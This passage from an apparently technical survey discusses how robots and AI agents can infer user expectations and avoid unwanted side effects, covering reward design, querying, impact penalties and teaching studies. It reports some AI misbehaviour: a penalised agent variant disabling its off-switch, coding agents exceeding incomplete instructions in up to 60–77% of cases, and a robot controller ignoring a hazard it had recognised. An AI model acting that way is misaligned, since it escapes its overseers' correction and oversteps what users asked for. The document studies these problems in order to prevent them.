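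A different version of the switches shows that the theorem does hold for some expectations that the robot could meet. A switch now sends a security robot to one of two floors, where it stays. The user wants each floor to have a frequency of at least 0.3.

| Switch | User's model | Robot model |
|---|---|---|
| Left | Either floor, equal chances | 10% upstairs, 90% downstairs |
| Right | 90% upstairs, 10% downstairs | Either floor, equal chances |

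Equal chances give each floor a frequency of 0.45, which is enough, but the uneven chances give 0.81 and 0.09, and 0.09 is too low. So the reward has to favour the left switch in the user's model and the right switch in the robot model. Let *a* again be the points for pressing left minus those for pressing right, and let *c* be the points per step upstairs minus those downstairs. The user's model requires *a* > 3.6*c* and the robot model requires *a* < 3.6*c*. No reward function can meet both conditions, whether it gives points for switches, floors or a mixture, even though the robot could meet the expectation by pressing right.

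*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves a similar result for tasks defined by which policies or sequences of events are acceptable. Each of several environments may have a suitable reward function even when no single function works in all of them. The paper also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a shared reward function when there is one, so a designer with both models could check whether one exists.

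### Working back from the reward

Sreedharan and Mechergui's algorithm is meant to recover the expectations behind a reward function. It assumes that the robot's software has the user's model, that the user expects an optimal policy, and that each expectation is either "never enter this state" or "enter this state at some point".

Under these assumptions, no optimal policy in the user's model ever enters a forbidden state, and all of them enter every goal state. The software can therefore sort the states with two linear programs for each:

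1. The first searches the optimal policies for one that enters the state. If there is none, the state might be forbidden.
2. The second searches them for one that avoids the state. If there is none, the state might be a goal.

Both lists can include extra states, but they cannot miss a real expectation. Picking out the states with high and low rewards would be less reliable, because a user may have rewarded a state only to steer the robot and may have given no reward to a state they thought the robot could never reach.

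Another linear program then looks for a policy in the *robot* model that enters every possible goal and no possibly forbidden state. It gives each state on the two lists a variable that measures how far the policy breaks the rule for that state, and minimises the sum. If the sum is 0, the robot can start. Otherwise the robot asks the user about the states with positive values, for example "do I need to avoid this?", updates the lists and tries again. The robot stops asking when it finds such a policy, when no policy can meet the confirmed expectations, or when it has no questions left.

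The rule for goals doesn't work as printed. It requires a state's frequency plus its variable to be at least 0, which is always true because neither can be negative. A robot following this rule could avoid every goal and still get a perfect score. A working program needs a small positive number in place of the 0.

With that correction, the algorithm handles the original switches without asking the user a question. In the user's model, the only optimal policy presses left and passes through the starting state and the safe state. The algorithm therefore treats those two states as possible goals and the unsafe state as possibly forbidden. In the robot model, pressing right passes through both possible goals and avoids the unsafe state. The robot presses right even though it earns none of the 10 points, because the algorithm uses the reward only to infer which states the user wants.

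Suppose the right switch really takes the robot through a corridor on its way to the safe state. No optimal policy in the user's model enters the corridor, so the corridor might be forbidden, and the robot has to ask the user. The software treats every state the user didn't expect the robot to enter as possibly forbidden, including harmless ones.

An appendix extends the method to users who might expect a slightly worse policy, using the noisily rational model from the greenhouse example. A state then counts as possibly forbidden if at least one sufficiently likely policy avoids it, and as a possible goal if at least one enters it. Many states will meet both conditions, and the robot has to ask about each one because it cannot both enter and avoid a state. This more realistic model of the user may therefore require many more questions.

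### The reward as evidence

An older approach also avoids taking the reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She has in mind only maps with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which her reward function does not score sensibly, and drives through it.

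Their method, *inverse reward design*, treats the stated reward as evidence about the true one. It assumes that designers tend to choose reward functions that work well in the environment they had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β · U)

U is how much true reward the robot would earn in that environment by following the stated reward, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing a reward. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

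Alice's environment had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava heavily explains her choice of reward function exactly as well as one that ignores it. The robot learns a lot about grass and dirt from her reward function, but nothing about lava.

Knowing this isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose it assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10 points for a lava square. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average reward still takes a short cut through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case over a sample of likely rewards. The short cut could lose 10 points, so the robot takes a detour that loses 2.

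The experiments used simulated maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered lava in fewer runs than one that took the reward literally. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square, but caution still helped. All methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as the target.

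Another test is more like the two-switch example. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, so Alice's reward could rely on either. On the test maps, lava gave the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

Inverse reward design can also solve the original two-switch problem if the robot treats the user's model as the environment the designer had in mind. Suppose the robot initially considers two possible true rewards equally likely, 1 point for reaching the safe state or 1 point for reaching the unsafe one, and β is 3. The user rewarded the left switch, which they believe leads to the safe state. That raises the probability that they want the safe state to 95%, so a robot that maximises the average reward presses the right switch. It doesn't need to ask the user a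 question or have a list of expectations.

This works because both candidates assign points to states. If the robot also considers that the user might want the left switch pressed for its own sake, the evidence fits that possibility equally well, and planning for the worst case doesn't favor either switch. Sreedharan and Mechergui avoid this ambiguity by defining expectations only in terms of states.

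### What the experiments compared

Sreedharan and Mechergui tested their algorithm in five domains, using four grid sizes per domain and five random versions of each size. The grids had 9 to 144 squares. The user wanted the robot to reach one goal and avoid some random squares, but was wrong about something in the environment. In the Walkway domain, for example, the user didn't know that the robot could use a movable walkway. A program that knew the user's expectations answered the algorithm's questions.

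One comparison method, which asks users about possible side effects, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The other was a simplified form of inverse reward design. These are the averages for the largest grid in each domain:

| Domain | Squares | Questions asked | Seconds needed | Expectations broken by simplified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 121 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
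| Obstacles | 121 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 144 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 121 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 81 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Across all grid sizes, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3, far fewer than the number of squares. Larger grids did not always need more questions, as Puddle needed 5 on 49 squares and only 2.4 on 121.

The paper points out that its algorithm never chooses a policy that breaks an expectation. But the algorithm may end without choosing a policy, and the results don't include how often that happened. The simplified inverse reward design always had to choose one, so some of the expectations it broke may have been impossible to meet.

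The comparison also put inverse reward design at a disadvantage in other ways. To save time, the researchers left out the probabilities, which are the core of the method. They took the two lists from their own algorithm, gave every possible goal a high reward and every possibly forbidden state a negative one, and let the robot maximise the total. This robot couldn't ask questions, while the other could and received correct answers. The table therefore gives good evidence that asking helps, but little evidence about whether it is better to infer expectations than rewards.

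The theorem can't explain the failures either. Each user in these tests had one goal and some forbidden squares, so a shared reward function existed whenever the robot could meet the expectations.

### Where the two approaches part

Sreedharan and Mechergui argue that their theorem rules out inverse reward design, because that method looks for one reward function that applies in both models. Their argument holds only where no such function exists, as with the security robot. In that example, every reward that makes the left switch best in the user's model also makes it best in the robot model, where it is the wrong switch. A robot given the user's expectation, at least 0.3 for each floor, would press the right-hand switch. But their algorithm couldn't find this expectation, because it handles only expectations that a state is reached "never" or "at some point", and both switches give the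 robot some chance of reaching each floor.

A reward function, on the other hand, shows how much things matter. If Alice's best route stays on dirt, the expectation algorithm treats grass and lava alike, as squares the robot may have to avoid. If every route crosses one or the other, the robot has to ask her. Inverse reward design uses her reward function, which already shows that grass is a small nuisance.

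Both approaches can involve asking questions. Sreedharan and Mechergui write that inverse reward design doesn't support questions, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be key. One reason was that a robot that always plans for the worst also avoids a pot of gold it has never seen before. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) added questions for the designer. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies the idea to robots that learn a reward from demonstrations. The robot estimates how reliably a person's behaviour reflects each feature of the task, and asks for an explanation when the demonstrations reveal almost nothing about a feature.

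Both approaches still need a description of the world the user had in mind. Tulli and colleagues relaxed this requirement in the tourist case by using a set of possible user models.

*Assistance games* have no written reward function. A person and an assistant act in the same environment to maximise one shared reward, but only the person knows the reward, so the assistant has to infer it as they act. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends this to an environment with about 10^400 possible rewards. An assistant that sees the person reach for the left switch will still infer the wrong reward unless it allows for the person's false belief about the switches.

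### How much a reward would have to convey

Rewarding the safe state instead of the switch solved the original case. But in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that rewarding outcomes becomes dangerous when the environment is complex and the agent is very capable. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A highly capable robot that maximises a slightly wrong reward may make large changes to the world to obtain it. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen safety threshold, which is no higher than the value of uninformed behaviour like the untrained robot's.

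Their main theorem gives the least information, in bits, that a safe reward function must contain about the true one:

information ≥ (1/p) · D

Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent has of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. *D* is larger when maximising an arbitrary reward gives a worse result relative to the safety threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, maximising an arbitrary reward yields about 0.001, and *p* is one in a million, then *D* is about 4 bits and the designer has to supply at least 4 million bits. The factor 1/*p* is there because the best outcome may be out of reach, so the designer also has to specify which other outcomes are safe.

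The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. People don't judge outcomes this way, since someone who objects to one greenhouse fire will object to another. Marklund and colleagues therefore also consider groups of outcomes with equal value, and argue that the bound can stay as large. But their argument assumes that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. A group like "the greenhouse doesn't burn down" contains so many outcomes that the robot can nearly always reach one of them, which would bring 1/*p* close to 1.

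They suggest limiting the agent's capabilities, or letting it keep learning what the designer wants while it works, partly by asking about outcomes it is unsure of. They have not yet shown when such learning would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

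## A robot among things nobody mentioned

Most of the methods described so far need some account of what the user had in mind, such as the user's model of the robot, their plan, or the world they pictured when they wrote a reward function. Another group of methods needs no such account and is designed to limit what the robot changes. Most of these date from 2018 to 2023, and their developers tested them on small simulated problems. The problem is still open, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists defining a system's objective without causing undesired side effects as a challenge.

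### Permission for every change

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) describe a robot that has to turn off a switch as quickly as is safe. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet and dirties it. The other routes lead through a closed door, and on two of them the robot also has to push aside a box that may hold something fragile. The user has not mentioned the carpet, the door or the boxes.

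The robot describes its surroundings with *features*, which resemble facts but can take more than two values, such as the position of a box. It sorts them into three groups:

- *Free* features, which it may change, such as its own location and the switch.
- *Locked* features, which it must leave alone.
- *Unknown* features, about which the user has said nothing.

Until the user says otherwise, the robot treats every unknown feature as locked. It finds the best route under this rule with a linear program like the one in the two-switch case. An added condition keeps the robot out of any state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

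In the greenhouse, this rule would prevent the fire without anyone needing to know what the user believes about hoses. But it would also forbid moving the pail, even if the robot put it back, because the condition applies to every state along the way. For such cases Zhang and colleagues suggest *revertible* features, which only have to return to their starting values by the end.

### Finding the features that matter

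A feature is *relevant* if the robot's best route would change it under at least one combination of permissions. Suppose a room contains a carpet and a closed door, both of unknown status, and the robot can reach its switch in four ways:

| Route | What it changes | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Over the carpet and through the door | carpet, door | 4 |
| Through the door, around the carpet | door | 7 |
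| Over the carpet, around the door | carpet | 9 |
| Around both | nothing | 12 |

The robot first plans as if it were allowed to change anything. The best route takes four steps and changes the carpet and the door, so both are relevant. It then plans with the carpet locked, with the door locked and with both locked. None of these routes changes anything else, so the search ends after four plans. If the room also held ten vases in out-of-the-way corners, the twelve unknown features would have 4,096 combinations of permissions, but the robot would still need only four plans and would never ask about the vases.

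The carpet, one door and two of the boxes are relevant in the original room. That gives 16 combinations, and another shortcut lets the robot skip 11 of them.

### Choosing one question

The robot may interrupt the user only once, with a question about a limited number of features. Suppose the limit here is one feature. These are the steps the robot will need after each question:

| What the user would allow | After asking about the carpet | After asking about the door |
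|---|---|---|
| Neither | 12 | 12 |
| Carpet only | 9 | 12 |
| Door only | 12 | 7 |
| Both | 9 | 7 |

The *regret* of a question is what the robot loses by not having asked a better one. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is a user who would have allowed only the door, and the robot walks 12 steps instead of 7, a regret of 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is a user who would have allowed only the carpet, with a regret of 3. The robot should therefore ask about the door. In general, it chooses the question q with the smallest maximum regret,

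MR(q) = max [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

where u is the value of the best permitted route after the answer, and the maximum runs over every other question q′ and every set c of features the user might allow. The four-step route plays no part here because it needs two permissions.

This rule doesn't depend on how likely each answer is. If 90% of users would let the robot cross the carpet and 10% would let it open the door, asking about the carpet leads to 9.3 steps on average and asking about the door to 11.5, but the robot would still ask about the door. Zhang and colleagues also measured average regret, using a fixed chance that the user allows each feature. Their method still did better than a greedy alternative unless that chance was close to 0 or 1.

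The 1,500 simulated trials used a grid of 36 squares with ten randomly placed carpets. The robot preferred walking on carpets but could always take a carpet-free route along the edge. The method matched an exhaustive search in every case, and its running time grew much more slowly as the questions covered more carpets. The greedy alternative, which builds up the question one route at a time, did nearly as well as the method when the question covered few carpets. The gap between them was largest for questions about four carpets when all ten were relevant. No people took part, so the trials don't show whether users find such questions easy to answer.

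All this assumes that the robot starts with a safe route, however slow. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops that assumption and looks for the fewest questions, on average, that either find a safe policy or prove that none exists. The greenhouse robot needs this version because every plan it has changes something it might not be allowed to change. The natural first question is whether it may move the pail, because that plan needs only one yes, while spraying needs a yes for the hose, the lamps and the fire.

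Current software agents are much less cautious. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on incomplete instructions for managing servers. On controls that many services share, such as traffic and capacity, agents did more than the instruction covered at rates that reached 60–77%, and they barely adjusted their behavior to how much damage an action could do. The same model asked a clarifying question in 31.8% of runs inside one program and in 10.5% inside another, so its caution depended partly on the software around it.

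Recognising a danger may not be enough for a household robot to avoid it. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twenty robot control systems in 91 hazardous scenes. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised a household risk but did not avoid it when it controlled the robot.

### What an intact vase suggests

A robot may be able to learn some of what its user wants from the state of the room, without taking up the user's time with questions. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. Alice has been walking around the room and the vase is still intact, so she has probably been taking care not to break it.

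To turn this into a calculation, the software gives each feature of the room, such as the number of broken vases, an unknown weight in Alice's reward function. For any set of weights θ, the probability of finding the room in its present state s₀ is

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

where the sum runs over every sequence of states and actions that could have led to s₀. The software assumes that Alice is noisily rational, and it searches for the weights that best explain s₀. The robot then maximises a combination of this inferred reward and the stated one.

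Suppose Alice has two equally short ways across the room, one of which knocks over the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time. If she does care, she avoids the vase on 95% of her trips. If we start with even odds that she cares, finding the vase intact after one trip raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5), or 66%. If it is still intact after five trips, the probability is 96%.

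In the simulated room, the robot walked around the vase although the stated reward covered only the door. In another room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, and the robot broke it. Alice would have left that vase alone whether or not she cared about it, so the robot couldn't infer her preference from the vase's condition. The robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered starting points from which she would have had to avoid the vase.

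The greenhouse resembles the second room. A user who has only watered from a pail never had to decide whether to spray the lamps, so the unbroken lamps are no evidence of how much they matter to the user. If the software wrongly assumed that the user knew about the hose, it would infer that the user had chosen to protect the lamps. It would then be right that the lamps matter, but its inference would rest on a choice the user never made.

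The robot also needs to know how long Alice has been in the room. It learns little about what she wants if it assumes too short a time, while assuming too long a time still lets it learn what to avoid but can make it underestimate what she wants done. For example, picking only two apples in 100 steps would suggest that she doesn't care much about apples. People also value some things they did not bring about. Shah and colleagues give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which exists in spite of human activity, so the method would not infer that anyone wants it.

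### Change compared with what?

A simpler approach is to penalise change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the robot's reward at every step:

reward − β · d(current state, baseline state)

Here d is some measure of the distance between two states, and β sets how heavily that distance is penalized. The penalty should be large enough to stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds, but small enough that it will still break eggs to make an omelette.

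The *baseline* is the state the robot compares the world with, and each obvious choice causes trouble:

| Baseline | What it is | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the robot began | In a sushi restaurant, the robot takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | The world if the robot had never done anything | The robot rescues a vase from the belt, collects its reward, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
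| Stepwise inaction | The world if the robot had skipped only its latest action | The penalty misses delayed damage unless the software also simulates what happens next |

Shah and colleagues saw an extreme case of the first problem. They penalized a robot for any change from the starting state and put it in a room with a moving toy train. The robot immediately broke the train, which kept the train in place.

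Krakovna and colleagues favour the stepwise inaction baseline but point out that doing nothing is not always harmless. If a robot is driving on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill any coffee in the car, so the baseline already includes the spill and the robot gets no penalty for causing one.

### How much change?

The distance d also needs a definition. The simplest one asks how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change then receives the maximum penalty, whether the robot breaks one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how many other states the robot has put out of reach:

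d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and R(x, s) is how easily the robot can get from x to s. In the simplest version, for a world without chance events, R is 1 if the robot can get there at all and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a room has two vases, which the robot can break but nobody can repair. Breaking one puts half of all states out of reach, namely those where that vase is intact, so d = 0.5. Breaking both leaves only a quarter of the states reachable, so d = 0.75. The second vase therefore adds less to the penalty than the first. With a hundred vases, breaking one still gives a penalty of 0.5 and breaking all of them gives just under 1, so a robot that has already broken a few has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help if someone can say which states matter.

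*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some extra reward functions that the robot doesn't pursue. Before each action a in state s, the robot calculates how much the action would change its ability to earn each of them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Qᵢ is the most the robot could still earn from the i-th extra reward function after taking the action. The software divides the sum by the robot's total ability to earn these rewards and multiplies the result by a strength λ.

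The extra reward functions can be random. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck for good. Five random functions were enough to prevent this, because many goals depend on being able to move the crate.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise a robot could disable its off-switch without penalty, because staying on increases what it can achieve. Turner and colleagues tested their method on this situation and four others. It passed all five tests when it had a model of the environment and could look several steps ahead, but a version without a model disabled the switch. The original form of relative reachability failed two tests, disabling the switch in one and putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and to its counting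 only losses, and expected it to pass with their choices for both. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, both measures did well with the stepwise baseline, but the off-switch test was not repeated with that baseline.

More recent methods keep the baseline and adjust other parts. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses stepwise inaction but penalises only harmful effects. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm compared with a reference action, such as a less invasive treatment for a patient facing surgery. The original method left the choice of λ to the designer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) instead raises λ after bad outcomes and lowers it after good ones until the rate of bad outcomes settles at a chosen target.

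### When the user expects a large change

None of these baselines is the state the user expects. We can work out how much this matters by counting facts outside the goal. Let *c* be the number of these facts that the robot changes, and *e* the number on which the user's expected state differs from the starting state. The goal state divergence then lies between |*c* − *e*| and *c* + *e*. If the user expects nothing but the goal to change, *e* is 0 and the divergence equals *c*, so the robot surprises the user least by changing as few of these facts as possible.

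Counting side effects and measuring divergence can rank robots in opposite orders. Suppose a user asks a robot to sweep the greenhouse floor and expects it to carry all ten pots outside first. A robot that sweeps around the pots has no side effects but a divergence of 10, while one that carries them out has ten side effects and a divergence of 0.

In the watering example, *e* is at most 1, because the user expects the pail either back in its place or left out. A robot that minimises change would fetch the pail, water the plants and put the pail back, without burning anything. The result would differ from what the user expects by at most one fact.

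Shah and colleagues' tests include wishes that require change. In one, the toy train stops unless someone gives it a new battery. One of two batteries is gone and the train is running, so the robot can infer that Alice wants it to keep running. In another, the robot finds apples in a basket near some trees and no stated task at all. The table shows whether each robot did what Alice wanted:

| Test | Follows the stated reward | Penalises any change | Relative reachability | Infers wishes from the room |
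|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Moving toy train | no | no | yes | yes |
| Train needs a battery, not mentioned in the reward | no | no | no | yes |
| Apples to pick | no | no | no | yes |
| Vase that Alice never passed | no | yes | yes | no |

The penalties protect things Alice never had occasion to protect, but they also discourage jobs that a robot could identify by inference. Shah and colleagues doubt whether a robot should always do these jobs, since it might do an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

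### Getting in other people's way

Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the *robot* can still do. A tall robot that puts a jar on a high shelf can easily get it back, but a shorter person can't. In their 2022 paper on planning, Klassen and colleagues use this example to explain why they consider other agents' abilities.

They distinguish two kinds of harm. A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached a goal before the robot acted but can't afterwards. A *policy side effect* occurs when the other agent can no longer reach a goal the way it had planned, even if another way exists. Each possible goal has a weight, and a plan's score is the total weight of the goals it blocks. If the weights are the probabilities that the next agent will want each goal, the plan with the lowest score is the least likely to get in that agent's way.

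The main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it crosses on its way to a factory. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither can cross oil. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can also clean the oil off up to three squares, and a better plan blocks only one goal. With that plan, the raccoon can still reach the fountain but not by its original path, which brings the policy side effects to two.

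To find such plans, they have an ordinary planner finish the robot's own task and save a copy of the resulting state. The planner then tries to reach each of the other agents' goals from that copy, with a penalty equal to the goal's weight for each one it gives up on.

The results also show that counting changed facts is a poor substitute for checking which goals a plan blocks. In the truck problem, ordinary planning changed 17 facts. A plan that changed as few as possible still changed 13 and blocked all three of the other agents' goals. In a floor-tile problem, minimising changes cut them from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Planning for the other agents' goals left one goal blocked in the truck problem and none in the other eleven problems. Finding that truck plan took 38 seconds, compared with half a second for ordinary planning.

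This score would rate the greenhouse fire as worse than the misplaced pail, whereas goal state divergence counts them equally. The fire blocks every goal that needs plants or lamps, while the pail on the floor doesn't block any. But someone has to list the goals, and the method covers only those that one agent might have immediately after the robot finishes.

*Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to robots that learn from rewards. The robot's reward also includes the return that others in the environment can expect afterwards.

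### Leaving false beliefs behind

A robot can also get in someone's way by leaving them with a wrong idea of where things are. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an *epistemic side effect* as a change, not specified in the robot's objective, in what someone knows or believes. The change may leave someone with a false belief or in ignorance, as when a robot moves things to places nobody knows about. Even a true belief can do harm, for example if someone learns about their own surprise party.

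Their method builds on *Be Considerate*. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward in proportion to

V(h, s)

averaged over the things the person might want. This is the return that a person who has observed h can expect if the world is really in state s. What they have observed determines what they will do, and the real state determines what happens when they do it.

They tested this in a simulated kitchen where a person uses the room after the robot has cooked a meal. The person can't see inside closed cupboards and doesn't watch the robot. The table gives the extra cost to the person in steps and injuries:

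| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that allows for what the person can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person looks for the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Person looks for the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Person looks for the dishes but checks only one cupboard | can't finish | 0 | 0 |
| Robot's shortest path knocks over a wet-floor sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Open cupboard reveals expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

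The ordinary robot puts everything in the nearest cupboard. The second robot uses the cupboard most convenient for a person who knew where everything was. The third puts each item back where the person expects it and loses four points for the extra time. In the last situation, the robot closes the cupboard door because the person would otherwise correctly believe there is food inside, eat it and get sick.

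In all five situations, though, the best robot leaves the room as it found it. A penalty for departing from the starting state would favour the same behaviour, but the experiments didn't include such a penalty. If something had to move, say because a cupboard had broken, the penalty would favour the smallest move, while the belief-based method would favour putting the object where the person would look next.

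Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand. Their method has no explicit model of beliefs and penalises a false belief only if it leads to a worse result for the person. They therefore list a proper model of people's beliefs as the first challenge for future work.

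## People teaching and correcting a robot: two measures of mismatch

The person in that simulated kitchen never told the robot anything or touched it. Real users show a robot how to do a job and push its arm when it goes wrong. Two research groups have used this behaviour to measure mismatch. One compares what a teacher meant to teach with what the robot learned. The other estimates how well a push on a robot arm fits any objective the robot knows.

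### Teaching a robot a puzzle

In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), Richter, Wersing and Vollmer asked people to teach a simulated robot, the RiddleBot, a puzzle called Superdoku. The puzzle has a 3×3 grid and 27 tokens in three shapes, three colours and three sizes. No shape, colour or size may appear twice in a row or column. The RiddleBot can place tokens but lacks concepts such as "blue" or "all shapes must differ".

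To teach it, a person shows it three tokens. Three blue ones teach it "blue", and three tokens of different shapes teach it "unique shapes". The teachers have to work out for themselves that the robot learns this way. With each demonstration they also type what they are trying to teach, in at most ten words. The robot never receives this text. A language model, ChatGPT 4 Turbo, matches it to a list of the concepts the robot can learn. The *Mental Model Mismatch Score* of a demonstration is then

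S = 1 − (concepts both intended and learned) / (concepts learned)

If the robot learned nothing, S is set to 1. The feedback is positive when S is 0, negative when S is 1, and mixed when S is in between.

The formula doesn't fit one of the paper's own examples. A teacher wants to show "different shapes and colors", but two of the three tokens are circles, so the robot learns only "unique colours". The paper gives this a score of 0.5. By the formula it is 0, because the one concept the robot learned was intended. Dividing by the number of *intended* concepts would give 0.5. The two versions can differ in either direction:

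| Teacher intends | Robot learns | S as printed | S divided by intended concepts | Concepts that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique colours | Unique colours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique shapes, unique colours | Unique colours | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Small | Small, unique shapes, unique colours | 0.67 | 0 | 2 |
| Large | Small, unique shapes, unique colours | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The printed formula omits what the teacher tried and failed to teach, while the other version omits anything extra the robot learned. The last column counts both, as goal state divergence does with facts.

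It is also unclear how much the feedback depends on earlier attempts. The examples base it on a single demonstration, but the method section uses a running average of all the scores so far. After four failures, a perfect demonstration scores 0 but lowers the average only from 1 to 0.8.

### Better teaching, same confusion

Richter and colleagues recruited 150 people online and split them into three groups of 50. Each person could give up to 25 demonstrations, and after every fifth one the robot filled in the grid using what it had learned. One group received feedback based on the mismatch score. The second was told only whether the last demonstration had taught the robot anything, and the third received no such feedback. A separate "supervisor" on the screen delivered the feedback so that people wouldn't think the robot could read what they typed.

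| Feedback | Average teaching score | Share of the maximum | "I have a correct mental model about how the RiddleBot learns" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch score | 10.52 | 80.9% | 2.06 |
| Whether the robot learned | 9.54 | 73.4% | 2.24 |
| None | 8.88 | 68.3% | 2.28 |

The advantage over no feedback is fairly clear (p = 0.0032), but the advantage over the simpler feedback is barely significant in a one-sided test and not significant in a two-sided test on the same figures (p ≈ 0.10).

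The mismatch score would plausibly help by discouraging mistaken teaching methods. When someone tries to teach "large" with three small tokens, the robot does learn something, so the simpler feedback is positive and encourages the mistake. But the mismatch score is 1, which gives the teacher a reason to try something else.

The paper also concludes that the teachers understood the robot better, but its evidence is mainly that the robot learned more concepts. The teachers who got the mismatch feedback didn't think they understood it better. Their rating was the lowest in the table, and they were less sure than the second group how the supervisor arrived at its score. Everyone typed their intentions, so the researchers could have compared mismatch scores across all three groups. They report only teaching scores and questionnaires, so it is unclear whether the mismatch itself shrank.

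Despite its name, the score compares an intention with a result and reflects beliefs about the robot only indirectly. A teacher who thinks the robot memorises the order of the tokens can still show three colours, type "unique colours" and score 0. Richter and colleagues acknowledge that they greatly simplify the mental model. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) notes that people in such studies adapt to an imperfect learner. Their behaviour late in a session is therefore partly a response to the robot's quirks and no longer shows how they would naturally teach.

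The score also covers only what the robot has learned. Many different grids obey the rules of Superdoku, so a teacher could score 0 throughout and still expect a different finished grid from the one the robot produces.

### A push the robot cannot explain

The RiddleBot's list of concepts contained everything it needed for the puzzle, but a household robot's list may leave out something it needs. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot arm that carries a cup too close to a woman's body, so she pushes the arm away. The robot's objective includes the cup's height above the table but not its distance from people. Her push also changes the cup's height, so an ordinary learning program infers that she wants the cup closer to the table.

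This is the missing vocabulary problem from the tea example, and goal state divergence can't detect it. Bobu and colleagues instead have the robot test whether *any* objective it can represent explains the push.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the general method. A candidate objective θ is a set of weights on features such as height above the table, and it assigns each possible push u a cost C_θ(u). The person is again assumed to be noisily rational:

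P(u | θ, β) = e^(−β · C_θ(u)) / Σ e^(−β · C_θ(u′))

where the sum runs over every push u′ the person could have made. In the earlier methods someone had to choose β. Here the robot infers it. If the push looks random (a β near 0) under every objective the robot knows, the person probably wants something else. Bobu and colleagues therefore call β the robot's *situational confidence*.

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), which is a probability for every combination of objective and confidence. After each push it becomes

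b′(θ, β) = P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Σ P(u | θ′, β′) · b(θ′, β′)

with the sum over all combinations. The weights in θ must have a fixed overall length. Otherwise, doubling them and halving β would give the same probabilities, and β would mean nothing.

### Two objectives and three pushes

Suppose the robot's model includes two objectives, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop, and two values of β, 0 and 3. The person can push the arm down towards the table, sideways away from the laptop, or away from their own body. Each of the first two pushes has a penalty of 0 under the objective it serves and 1 under the other. The third has a penalty of 1 under the laptop objective but 0.5 under the table objective, because it happens to lower the cup a little.

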